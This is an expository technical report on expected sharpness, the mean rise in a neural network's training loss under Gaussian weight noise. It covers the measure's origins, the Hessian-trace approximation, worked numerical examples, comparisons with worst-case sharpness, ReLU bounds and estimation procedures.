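# Expected sharpness under Gaussian weight noise as a measure of flat minima in neural networks

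## What expected sharpness is and why it was proposed

The expected sharpness of a trained neural network is the average increase in its training loss when random Gaussian noise is added to its weights. A high value means that small random changes to the weights typically make the network fit the training data much worse. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues proposed the measure in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), when they were looking for a property that would explain why some trained networks do well on new data while others that fit the training data equally well do not.

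### Training loss, test error and the generalisation gap

A neural network is a function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. In the plainest kind, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The usual choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone: φ(z) = max{0, z}. A network with d layers and weight matrices W₁ to W_d computes

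f_w(x) = W_d φ(W_{d−1} φ(… φ(W₁x)))

where x is the input (the pixels of an image, say) and w stands for all the weights strung together in one long vector. In classification the output is one score per class, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

Training adjusts w until the outputs match a set of examples with known answers. A loss function measures the mismatch. For classification it is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. The training loss L̂(w) is the average over all training examples. The training error is a cruder measure, the fraction of training examples that the network gets wrong.

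The standard way of lowering the loss is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step it takes a random handful of examples, the batch B, computes the slope of their average loss with respect to every weight, and moves the weights a little way downhill:

w ← w − η · (1/|B|) Σ_{i∈B} ∇ℓ_i(w)

Here ℓ_i is the loss on example i, ∇ℓ_i is its slope, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The batch size |B| is typically between 32 and 512 (Keskar et al., 2016, *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*). A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the slope over the full training set, so two runs on the same data can end at quite different weights.

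The goal of training a network is low error on new data. Researchers estimate this error by the test error, the fraction of mistakes on examples held back from training. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on its training data. Some papers use loss instead of error. For example, *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the gap as test loss minus training loss. Keskar and colleagues use the term differently, for the test accuracy that a network loses when trained with large batches.

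### Many solutions with zero training error

A small linear model shows that fitting the training data does not determine the predictions on new inputs. Let the prediction be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the training set hold one example, the input (1, 1) with the answer 2. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fit it perfectly, but on the new input (1, 0) they predict 2, 1 and 0. Every other point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 also fits, because the model has two weights and the example puts only one condition on them. Which solution results depends on the training procedure. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that SGD on a linear model converges to a solution with small norm (the length of the weight vector). In this example, SGD started from zero converges to (1, 1).

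Neural networks are in the same position on a much larger scale. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of the Inception image classifier with 1,649,402 weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes with 50,000 training images. Without the usual extra training aids, it correctly classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images. When they replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained the same network in the same way, it again reached 100% on the training set, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, this is about 103,000 weights, a small fraction of what such classifiers have.

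Random labels contain nothing to learn, but Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced the same contrast with correct labels. They trained ResNet18, another common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD. Starting from ordinary random weights, it reached 84.8% test accuracy. When they first fitted it to copies of the training images with random labels and some pixels blanked out, then trained it on the true labels, it reached only 56.0%. Both networks had 100% training accuracy. Training aids such as random cropping and a penalty on large weights, used together, nearly erased the difference (94.7% against 94.2%), so a bad solution of this kind is avoidable. But the two networks with 100% training accuracy have the same training error and number of weights, so telling them apart requires another quantity, ideally one that can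 be computed from the weights and the training data alone.

### Flat minima

One candidate is the shape of the loss around the point where training stopped, which is loosely called a minimum. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that the cross-entropy loss reaches zero only as the network's outputs grow without limit, so training ends at a finite point where the loss could still fall. According to Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, the low-loss points of a large network typically form connected valleys rather than isolated pits.

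Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, proposed that the wide places in this landscape are the good ones. They defined a flat minimum as a "large connected region" of weight settings over which the error stays roughly constant. Their argument for preferring it is about how many bits it takes to write the network down. Suppose that weight w_i can move by Δw_i in either direction before the network's outputs change noticeably. To record the weight, start with an interval of possible values, cut it in half, write down a 1 or a 0 for the half that holds the weight, and repeat until what remains lies within the tolerance. Each cut costs one bit. Over the whole network the cost is, up to a constant,

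−Σ_i log₂ Δw_i

so wide tolerances make for a short description. If every weight in the Inception network above tolerated ten times as much error, the description would shrink by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per weight: some 5.5 million bits in all. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added a condition of balance. For a given total tolerance, the description is shortest when the permitted error in each weight disturbs the output by the same amount.

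The minimum description length principle links a short description to good performance on new data. Under this principle, if two models fit the data equally well, the one that takes fewer bits to describe should be trusted more, because it can store less about the accidental features of its training sample. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) presents a more geometric argument alongside this one. Changing a classifier's weights shifts the boundaries it draws between classes. If sizeable changes leave every training example on the correct side, the boundaries must be some distance from the examples, which is desirable.

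Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built a training algorithm that searches for flat minima and tested it on small problems. In one, with 200 noisy training points, the lowest achievable error rate on new points was 9.27%. Ten ordinary networks had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, while ten trained with the new algorithm were 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. These networks had only 20 hidden units, so the results are weak evidence about networks with millions of weights.

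The 1997 argument, taken alone, seems to me open to a serious objection. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, observe that classical learning theory has theorems linking the simplicity of a whole class of models to a small generalisation gap, but that they know of none for the simplicity of a single model. The length of a description also depends on the code used, so a description that is short in one code can be long in another. A network's weights are themselves only one way to encode the function it computes. This leaves open whether flatness goes along with good performance in practice.

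The experimental evidence is mixed too. Fan and colleagues trained networks on small and large portions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and measured the size of the low-loss region around each network, using the training loss on the small portion. The networks trained on more data sat in smaller, sharper regions but did far better on new digits, so flatter is not always better. However, those networks saw different amounts of data. When Fan and colleagues varied only the batch size, larger regions did go with higher test accuracy.

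### From the worst case to the average

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's region is hard to measure in a space with millions of dimensions. Keskar and colleagues replaced it with a search of the immediate neighbourhood: how high can the training loss go if every weight may change a little? In the notation used above, their worst-case sharpness is

ζ_α(w) = [ max L̂(w + ν) − L̂(w) ] / [ 1 + L̂(w) ], with the maximum over all ν such that |ν_i| ≤ α(|w_i| + 1)

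The vector ν holds one change for each weight, and α controls how large the changes can be. The limit α(|w_i| + 1) grows with the size of the weight, and the added 1 lets a weight of zero move. With α = 0.0005, a weight of 0 can shift by 0.0005 and a weight of 3 by 0.002. The denominator hardly matters for a well-trained network, whose training loss is close to zero. Keskar and colleagues also multiply the result by 100. Finding the true maximum is infeasible, so they ran ten steps of a standard optimisation routine and took the loss it reached, which can only understate the worst case. They used the measure to argue that training with large batches leads to sharper minima.

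Neyshabur and colleagues kept the idea of disturbing the weights and replaced the maximum with an average. Expected sharpness is

E_{ν∼N(0, σ²I)} [ L̂(w + ν) ] − L̂(w)

The last term, L̂(w), is the training loss of the trained network. In the first term, ν is again a vector with one entry per weight, but now its entries are random. They are drawn from N(0, σ²I), the Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance σ²I. Because I is the identity matrix, the entries are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the noise scale. L̂(w + ν) is the loss of the network on the same training examples after the noise is added to its weights, and E is the average over all possible draws of the noise. If a network has a training loss of 0.02, and its loss averages 0.07 over many noisy copies, its expected sharpness is 0.05. This value depends on σ and can't be interpreted without it.

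The reason for averaging is theoretical. Neyshabur and colleagues wanted a quantity that would guarantee a small generalisation gap and be low for networks trained in practice. They also wanted it to be higher for networks fitted to random labels than for those fitted to true ones, to fall when a wider network generalises better, and to separate good solutions from bad when different training methods all reach zero training error. They claimed that sharpness alone does not control generalisation, since rescaling the weights can artificially raise or lower sharpness. Sharpness together with the norm of the weights might control it, because the two appear as separate terms in a bound on the error of a network with noisy weights.

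### Other meanings of the word

In the literature, "sharpness" refers to several quantities. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, noted that flatness had no settled definition and listed the versions then in use: the volume of the low-loss region, the worst-case rise in loss, and two measures of curvature. The curvature measures come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction. Its trace, the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each weight, is the total curvature.

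The word "sharpness" is most likely to mislead when it means the largest eigenvalue. Huang and Deng use it in that sense when they describe how gradient descent on the full training set increases it until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate. That finding concerns a single direction and does not settle what happens to the average over random noise. Expected sharpness also has a second name, "average-case sharpness", which *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) uses for the mean rise in loss under Gaussian noise, in a form that also allows a different noise scale for each weight.

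In this report, expected sharpness is the mean training loss after adding Gaussian noise to the weights, minus the training loss without noise. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in training loss that any weight change up to a fixed size can cause.

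## What the average over noise measures

When the noise is small, expected sharpness depends only on the total curvature of the training loss at the trained weights. With larger noise, it also depends on the shape of the loss farther from those weights, so the sharpness ranking of two networks can change with the noise level.

### The small-noise formula

For a small weight change ν, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the training loss by its current value, a slope term and a curvature term:

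L̂(w + ν) ≈ L̂(w) + Σ_i g_i ν_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij ν_i ν_j

Here g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i, and H_ij is the Hessian's entry for weights i and j. Expected sharpness is the average of the last two terms over the noise. The slope term averages to zero, because the noise is as likely to push a weight up as to push it down by the same amount. In the curvature term, the products ν_i ν_j for two different weights also average to zero, because the entries of ν are independent. Only the squares ν_i² remain, and each averages σ². This leaves

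expected sharpness ≈ (σ²/2) Σ_i H_ii = (σ²/2) tr(H)

where tr(H) is the Hessian trace. Doubling a small noise scale therefore quadruples the expected sharpness.

Wang, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Generalization Properties in Neural Networks*, derived a more general form of the formula, in which each weight has its own noise scale and each second derivative is scaled by its weight's noise variance. Magnitude-scaled noise, whose standard deviation grows with the size of the weight, is a special case. They also showed that, if the noise stays inside the region where ρ applies, expected sharpness exceeds the formula by at most (ρ/6) E‖ν‖³, where ‖ν‖ is the length of the noise vector and ρ limits how fast the Hessian can change between nearby points.

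A function with two weights, which Ahn, Jadbabaie and Sra (2024), in *How to Escape Sharp Minima with Random Perturbations*, use as an example, lets us check the formula exactly:

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁x₂ − 1)²

A network that multiplies its input by x₁ and then by x₂ has squared error (x₁x₂ − 1)² when the input and the correct output are both 1. The weights (1, 1) fit perfectly. The second derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are both 2 there, so the trace of the Hessian H is 4 and the approximation (σ²/2)·tr(H) gives an expected sharpness of 2σ². Adding independent Gaussian noise ν₁ and ν₂, each with variance σ², to the weights makes the error ν₁ + ν₂ + ν₁ν₂, and the average of its square is exactly 2σ² + σ⁴. At σ = 0.1 the exact expected sharpness is 0.0201 and the approximation gives 0.02. At σ = 1 the exact value is 3 and the approximation gives 2.

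### Away from a minimum

The derivation does not assume that w is a minimum. At (2, 1) in the example, the loss is 1 and the slopes are 2 and 4, so the point is not a minimum. Yet the expected sharpness is only 5σ² + σ⁴, or 0.0005 at σ = 0.01, because the slopes contribute nothing to the average. Noise at this scale has a typical length of about 0.014, and a step of that length straight uphill raises the loss by about 0.064, more than a hundred times as much.

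*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* proves in general that, for small weight changes, the gradient cancels out of the average but dominates the worst case wherever it is not zero. Training usually stops while the loss could still fall, so worst-case sharpness can partly reflect how far the run was from converging. Expected sharpness at small σ does not have this problem.

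Negative curvature is a more serious difficulty. The trace is also the sum of the Hessian's n eigenvalues, where n is the number of weights. The eigenvalues are the curvatures along n perpendicular directions. If the loss bends downwards in one of these directions, its eigenvalue is negative and cancels positive ones in the sum. At the point (0, 0) in the example, the slopes are zero and the eigenvalues are 2 and −2. Moving both weights the same way lowers the loss, and moving them in opposite ways raises it. The trace is 0 and the expected sharpness is σ⁴, which is 0.0001 at σ = 0.1, although the surface is far from flat and the network's answer is wrong. If the negative curvatures outweigh the positive ones, the expected sharpness is below zero.

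Training can reach such points. *Flatland* (2026) describes runs with large steps that reach points where positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in pairs and the trace settles at about 2. In some of these runs, the largest eigenvalue stuck at its lowest possible value, 2/K for a network with K outputs, and during that time the networks classified no better than random guessing. A low expected sharpness is therefore informative only when the training loss is also low.

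*Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) accordingly accepts the trace as an indicator of sharpness where the Hessian is positive definite (every eigenvalue is above zero). Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, instead set the negative eigenvalues to zero in their bound on test loss. This would leave a trace of 2 at (0, 0), but the result is no longer the average rise in loss under noise.

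### Average against worst case

Suppose that two networks have each reached a true minimum. At minimum A, one eigenvalue is 100 and all the others are zero. At minimum B, 1,000 eigenvalues are 0.2 and the others are zero. The trace is 100 for A and 200 for B. At σ = 0.01 the formula gives

- A: (0.01²/2) × 100 = 0.005
- B: (0.01²/2) × 200 = 0.01

so B is twice as sharp on average.

A fair comparison with the worst case needs weight changes of the same size. The noise vector has n entries, each with an average square of σ², so its squared length averages nσ² and its length is about σ√n. In a large network the length hardly varies from one draw to the next. If A and B have 10,000 weights each, noise with σ = 0.01 has length of about 1. The worst weight change of length 1 lies entirely along the direction of highest curvature and raises the loss by half the largest eigenvalue, as long as the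 quadratic approximation holds that far. The increase is 50 for A and 0.1 for B, so A is 500 times as sharp in the worst case.

The random noise raises A's loss so little because it spreads its length evenly over 10,000 directions, with only about 0.01 of it along the steep one. Noise of length r raises the loss by r²/2 times the mean eigenvalue on average and r²/2 times the largest eigenvalue at worst. The mean eigenvalue is the trace divided by n. Ahn and colleagues define flatness by this mean, partly because larger models tend to have larger traces from having more weights.

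Trained networks can combine the features of A and B. *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (2022) tracked the eigenvalues of a curvature matrix in small networks trained on a two-class problem, and the largest was much larger than the second largest. Such a steep direction need not dominate the average. If a network had A's eigenvalue of 100 and a million eigenvalues of 0.0002, the small ones would make up two thirds of the trace.

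The trace and the largest eigenvalue can also move in opposite directions because they depend on a model's coefficients in different ways, and this difference matters for new data. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* shows this on a diagonal linear network, a linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights, β_i = u_i v_i. When the input data are suitably standardised and the network fits the training data perfectly, the trace is proportional to the sum of u_i² + v_i² over all coefficients, and the largest eigenvalue is proportional to the largest of these terms. If u_i and v_i are equal in size, the trace is therefore proportional to the sum of the |β_i|, and the largest eigenvalue is proportional to the largest |β_i|.

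A solution with a single coefficient of 3 is flatter on average but sharper in the worst case than one with ten coefficients of 0.5, because its coefficients have a smaller sum (3 versus 5) but a larger maximum (3 versus 0.5). A small sum is the better sign of low test error when the true relationship involves only a few inputs, and a small maximum is better when it involves many inputs about equally. In the paper's experiment with 200 such networks, trained on a problem where 90% of the true coefficients were zero, the trace and the top eigenvalue could even rank the networks in reverse order when curvature was adjusted for the size of the weights. No sharpness measure can therefore be the right one for every dataset.

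Researchers disagree about which eigenvalue statistic to prefer. Ahn and colleagues choose the trace, arguing that the largest eigenvalue has shown only limited correlation with performance. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* calls the largest eigenvalue more important for generalisation.

### Between the average and the worst case

Some measures lie between these extremes. *Zeroth-Order Sharpness-Aware Learning with Exponential Tilting* (2025) uses a tilted average, which gives noise draws with a high loss extra weight. The parameter t controls how much. Near t = 0 the tilted average is the ordinary one, and as t grows, the worst draws count for more and more. At a minimum with a quadratic loss, the tilted version of expected sharpness works out to

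−(1/2t) Σ_i ln(1 − tσ²λ_i)

where λ_i are the eigenvalues and t must be small enough to keep every logarithm defined. With σ = 0.01, minimum A scores 0.005 and B scores 0.010 when t is close to zero. At t = 80 they tie at about 0.010. At t = 95, A has risen to 0.016 while B has barely moved. The verdict on which minimum is sharper thus depends on how much weight one gives to rare bad draws.

The gap between average and worst case also depends on whether the worst weight change is chosen once for the whole training set or separately for each example. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) analyses a training method that tries to lower worst-case sharpness. It proves that, in the limit of small changes, taking the worst case for each example and then averaging again gives half the Hessian trace. This is because, in its setting, the loss on a single example curves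 in only one direction, so the largest eigenvalue of that example's Hessian equals its trace.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and at minimum B each example's loss has curvature 200 in a direction of its own. Averaging over the examples divides each curvature by 1,000, which gives B's 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.2. At minimum A, every example's loss has curvature 100 in the same direction. If all the examples get the same weight change of length r, the worst such change raises the mean loss by 50r² at A and 0.1r² at B. If each example gets its own worst change, the mean rise is 50r² at A and 100r² at B, so B is twice as sharp as A, as it was under random noise.

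### How the noise scale changes the ranking

The formula (σ²/2) tr(H) ranks networks in the same order at every σ, because σ² multiplies all of them alike. The ranking can change once the noise reaches beyond the region where the quadratic approximation holds. One weight is enough to show it. Let minimum A have curvature 100 and a loss that stops rising at 0.02, so that it looks like a narrow slot in a low plateau. Let minimum B have curvature 4 and a loss that goes on rising without limit:

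- A: loss = min(50x², 0.02)
- B: loss = 2x²

| Noise scale σ | Expected sharpness of A | Expected sharpness of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0046 | 0.0002 |
| 0.3 | at most 0.02 | 0.18 |

The order of A and B reverses just below σ = 0.1: A is over twenty times as sharp as B at σ = 0.01, and B is at least nine times as sharp as A at σ = 0.3. For A, the small-noise formula gives 0.005 at σ = 0.01, which overstates the sharpness by less than 10%. At σ = 0.3 it gives 4.5, which is useless as an estimate.

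A σ that looks small for each weight can still move a network far, because the length of the noise is σ√n. With σ = 0.01, this length is 12.8 for the Inception classifier with 1,649,402 weights and about 840 for a language model with 7 billion weights. The error limit of Wang and colleagues depends on the cube of this length, so at a fixed σ and ρ, going from 10,000 weights to a million raises the limit a thousandfold.

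In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of language models in random Gaussian directions and tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The models had 7 or 8 billion weights and included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their scores stayed the same up to some distance, then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B on the safety test, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the score unchanged at σ = 0.01. But when they searched for the worst direction of the same length, even a short move along it destroyed every ability they tested.

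The curvature at the centre of such a basin does not show where its edge lies. However, these results are about the share of tasks answered correctly, whereas expected sharpness uses the training loss. The landscape was smooth in tests based on the probabilities that the models assign to answers.

Experiments also show that σ affects how sharpness ranks trained image classifiers. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* compared sharpness with test error across ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the Kendall rank correlation (τ), which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. With magnitude-scaled noise and the networks' outputs brought to a common scale, τ fell from 0.18 at a noise scale of 0.05 to −0.43 at 0.4, so sharper networks tended to have slightly higher test error at the smaller scale but lower test error at the larger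 one. With plain Gaussian noise, τ stayed between 0.14 and 0.28 over the same range of scales.

Cheng and colleagues found that the noise scale matters more than the choice between the trace and the top eigenvalue. They compared pairs of trained networks in which one network had both lower sharpness and smaller weights, and counted how often that network still had the larger generalisation gap. For the image classifier VGG13, trained without normalisation layers, this happened in 61.0% of pairs when they measured sharpness by the Hessian trace and in 59.0% when they used the top eigenvalue. When they replaced each measure with a version that uses a large weight change, at a scale of 0.5 relative to the size of each weight, the rates fell to 3.0% and 5.6%.

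A change that large gives little information about curvature at the minimum itself. It also helped less for a Wide ResNet without normalisation layers, where the rate for the trace fell only from 51.0% to 40.0%. The two studies disagree on whether more noise improves the measure.

### What makes a ReLU network sharp

The Hessian formula requires a smooth loss, but a ReLU has a kink at zero. For example, the loss max{0, w} has a second derivative of zero on either side of w = 0, but adding noise at w = 0 gives a mean loss of σ/√(2π), or about 0.004 at σ = 0.01. This mean grows in proportion to σ instead of σ². *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) deals with this by choosing σ so small that, with high probability, no ReLU in the network crosses its kink.

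Neyshabur and colleagues proved a theorem that does not need this restriction and that links expected sharpness to the structure of the network. For a given input x, a unit is active if the ReLU passes its value on and silent otherwise. Noise can alter the output by changing the weights of the active units and by making some units switch between active and silent. The theorem bounds each effect separately.

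**Noise with the active units held fixed.** If no unit switches, the network is just a product of matrices, and one can multiply out the noisy version. With two layers, the change in the output is

(W₂ + ν₂)(W₁ + ν₁)x − W₂W₁x = W₂ν₁x + ν₂W₁x + ν₂ν₁x

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the noise matrices. Lemma 1 in the paper bounds the average size of each term relative to the output. The terms with noise in one layer are at most γ₁ and γ₂, and the term with noise in both is at most γ₁γ₂. The sum is (1 + γ₁)(1 + γ₂) − 1. For d layers, the average change relative to the size of the output is at most

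∏_i (1 + γ_i) − 1, with γ_i = σ_i √(h_i h_{i−1}) / (μ² ‖W_i‖)

Here σ_i is the noise scale in layer i, h_i is the number of units in that layer, and ‖W_i‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The numerator is the typical norm of the noise matrix, by the same argument that gave σ√n. So γ_i is the ratio of the typical noise norm to the weight norm in layer i, divided by μ².

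The number μ comes from condition C1, which requires neighbouring layers to interact strongly. If any stack of consecutive layers is split in two at a layer with h units, the norm of the matrix for the whole stack must be at least μ/√h times the product of the norms of the matrices for the two parts. Unrelated random matrices would give μ of about 1. A very small μ means that most of the signal from one part has little effect on the next part's output.

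Suppose a network has one input and two hidden units, ignoring the ReLUs. The weights into the hidden units are 1 and 0, and the weights out of them are 0.01 and 1, so an input of 1 produces an output of 0.01. Changing the second unit's incoming weight from 0 to 0.1 raises the output to 0.11, eleven times its former value. Each layer has a norm of about 1, but the original output is so small that a little noise in one weight can change it by many times its value.

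For a sense of scale, take ten layers of 1,000 units, μ = 1/4, a norm of 30 for every layer, and σ = 0.0001. A typical weight is then about 0.03, some 300 times the noise. For each layer

γ = 0.0001 × 1,000 / (1/16 × 30) ≈ 0.053

and the bound is 1.053¹⁰ − 1, or about 0.68. On average the noise changes the output by at most 68% of its size. With μ = 1 the bound would be about 3%. With 20 layers and μ = 1/4 it would be 183%, so at a fixed noise scale the bound still grows exponentially with depth. The authors' statement that their result depends only linearly on depth comes from making the noise in each layer smaller as the network gets deeper.

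Strictly, Lemma 1 uses only the norm of the active units' weights. If half of the units are inactive and all units have equal weights, γ rises to about 0.075 and the bound to about 1.07.

A large change in the output can change the loss only slightly. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's score is higher by 10, which gives a cross-entropy loss of about 0.00005. If that lead shrinks by 68%, to 3.2, the loss is still only 0.04. The theorem does not account for this because it multiplies the output change by the steepest slope the loss can have.

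Neyshabur's doctoral thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), also gives a bound that does not require condition C1. This bound depends on the product of all the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. For a random 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with norm 30, this factor is about 1.9, so the product over ten such layers is about 600, whatever the size of the actual output. The assumption about μ allows the bound in Lemma 1 to depend on the actual output instead.

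**Units that switch.** Two more conditions limit the damage from switching. Condition C2 requires that few units sit close to their kink: the share of units in a layer whose input lies within δ of zero is at most C₂δ. With C₂ = 5, at most 5% of the units lie within 0.01 of switching. Condition C3 rules out silent units with huge weights, since one of those could transform the output if noise woke it up. It limits the norm of the weights coming into any one unit to C₃ times a typical value for the layer. Under all three conditions, the theorem bounds the relative change from switching, up to a constant factor, by

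∏_i (1 + γ_i C₂C₃) × [∏_i (1 + γ_i C_δ C₂) − 1], with C_δ = 2√ln(dh/δ)

where h is the width of the widest layer and δ is now the probability with which the bound may fail.

In a test on a network with ten layers of 1,000 hidden units, more than 10 million weights, trained on MNIST, μ was at least 1/4, C₂ at most 5 and C₃ at most 3. These values are mild, but the theorem's bound is still loose. With these values and δ = 0.01 in the example above, the switching term is about 20 million times the size of the output. To bring it down to about 1, σ would have to shrink to roughly 0.000003, one ten-thousandth of a typical weight. The theorem helps identify what can make a ReLU network sharp, but it is too loose to estimate how sharp a given network is.

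In the same experiment, the trained network and its random starting weights were very similar on all three conditions. Any effect training had on this network's expected sharpness therefore did not come from bringing those conditions about.

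## How the measure is computed

Expected sharpness is an average over all possible noise vectors, so researchers estimate it from a limited number of random draws. Each draw requires one or two evaluations of the network and no derivatives. The estimate is easy to compute, but it depends on several settings that vary between papers and are not always reported.

### The procedure

To estimate the expected sharpness of a trained network at noise scale σ:

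1. Fix the trained weights w, and switch off any training aid that makes the network's output random.
2. Choose a set of training examples and compute the average loss on them at w.
3. Draw a noise vector ν, with an independent Gaussian entry of standard deviation σ for each weight.
4. Compute the average loss at w + ν on the same examples, and subtract the loss from step 2.
5. Restore the original weights and repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh noise until there are K differences.
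6. Average the differences to get the estimate. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √K.

If 100 differences have an average of 0.050 and a standard deviation of 0.030, the estimate is 0.050 with a standard error of 0.003.

Steps 2 and 4 must use the same examples because some training examples are harder than others. Suppose the loss without noise is 0.01 on one batch and 0.05 on another. Subtracting the first from a noisy loss on the second would add 0.04 to the result, nearly as much as the sharpness in this example. A researcher can use a new batch for every draw, as long as they recompute the loss without noise on each one. The standard error then includes variation from the choice of examples as well as from the noise, whereas it includes only the noise if every draw uses the same batch.

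### Two published protocols

In their 2017 experiments, Neyshabur and colleagues averaged the loss over 1,000 noise draws, evaluating each on a mini-batch of 64 examples. This gives 64,000 single-example evaluations, a little more than one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set. They repeated the measurement for a range of noise levels. They had trained the networks that could reach zero training error until the cross-entropy loss was below 0.0001, so the loss of those networks without noise was negligible.

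Their noise was not the uniform noise in the definition of expected sharpness. Weight w_i received Gaussian noise with standard deviation

α(10|w_i| + 1)

where α sets the overall level. With α = 0.001, a weight of 0 gets noise of 0.001, a weight of 0.03 gets 0.0013, and a weight of 1 gets 0.011. The noise is nearly uniform for weights well below 0.1 in size and nearly proportional to the weight well above that. The small-noise formula changes accordingly, to

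(α²/2) Σ_i (10|w_i| + 1)² H_ii

so the curvature for a weight of 1 counts 121 times as much as the curvature for a weight of 0. A value from this protocol therefore cannot be set beside one measured with uniform noise, even if α and σ are equal.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used uniform noise with σ = 0.01. They tracked expected sharpness during training to see whether different training methods moved a network out of a sharp minimum. They averaged each measurement over 1,000 noise draws for a small image classifier with 11,330 weights and over 100 for the much larger VGG-11.

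### How many draws are enough

Near a minimum, the sampling error follows from the Hessian's eigenvalues. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation for every weight also has that standard deviation along every eigenvector, so the rise in loss from a single draw is

(σ²/2) Σ_i λ_i z_i²

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues and the z_i are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each z_i² has mean 1 and variance 2. The rise therefore has mean (σ²/2) tr(H) and variance (σ⁴/2) Σ λ_i², and the sum Σ λ_i² is the trace of H². Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative error of one draw:

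√(2 tr(H²)) / tr(H)

The noise scale cancels, so a smaller σ does not make the estimate more or less precise as long as the quadratic approximation holds.

The error differs widely between minima A and B from the previous section. Minimum A has a single non-zero eigenvalue, so one draw has an error of √2, or 141%. Averaging 1,000 draws divides this by √1,000, which leaves 4.5%. Minimum B has 1,000 equal eigenvalues, so a single draw has an error of only 4.5%. Reducing the error to 1% would take 20,000 draws for A and 20 for B. The distribution at A is also skewed, with about two draws in three below the true average and a few far above it.

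If no eigenvalue of the Hessian is negative, the error is at most 141% for a single draw, 14% for 100 draws and 4.5% for 1,000. At a sharp minimum of their small classifier, Zhu and colleagues found that the 140th eigenvalue was about 1% of the largest. If each eigenvalue is smaller than the one before it by a constant factor, the error is about 18% for a single draw, 1.8% for 100 draws and 0.6% for 1,000. The error would be larger if the first few eigenvalues fell more steeply.

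Away from a minimum, the slope can make the estimate unreliable. Its contribution averages to zero over all possible noise vectors, but it adds a variance of σ²‖g‖² to each draw, where ‖g‖ is the length of the slope vector. At the point (2, 1) in the two-weight example of the previous section, the slopes are 2 and 4. With σ = 0.01, the expected sharpness there is 0.0005, but single draws have a standard deviation of about 0.045, roughly 90 times as large. Getting within 10% would take about 800,000 draws. Using each noise vector twice, once as ν and once as −ν, and averaging the two results fixes this because the slope terms cancel exactly within each pair.

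### The inverse version: fixing the damage

At a fixed σ, one network may lose almost no accuracy while another is reduced to guessing, and neither value is then very informative. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), which compares thousands of image classifiers, instead finds the largest σ at which the noisy network's average training error is at most 0.1 (10%). It reports 1/σ², so that a higher number means a sharper minimum, as with expected sharpness.

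They find σ by binary search:

1. Set a lower and an upper limit for σ.
2. Take the midpoint and make several noisy copies of the network at that scale.
3. Estimate each copy's accuracy on random batches of training examples, and average over the copies.
4. If accuracy has dropped by more than 0.1, make the midpoint the new upper limit. Otherwise make it the new lower limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the limits are close together.

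Suppose the search limits for σ are 0 and 0.2, and accuracy drops by 0.6 at the midpoint of 0.1. That drop is too large, so the next trial is at 0.05. If the drop there is 0.04, which is too small, the search moves up to 0.075. Jiang and colleagues searched fewer than 20,000 preset values of σ, which takes at most 15 halvings. The method assumes that the drop grows steadily with σ, which they report for almost all their networks. Each accuracy is an estimate, so using too few noisy copies can send the search the wrong way at a step, and later steps cannot correct this.

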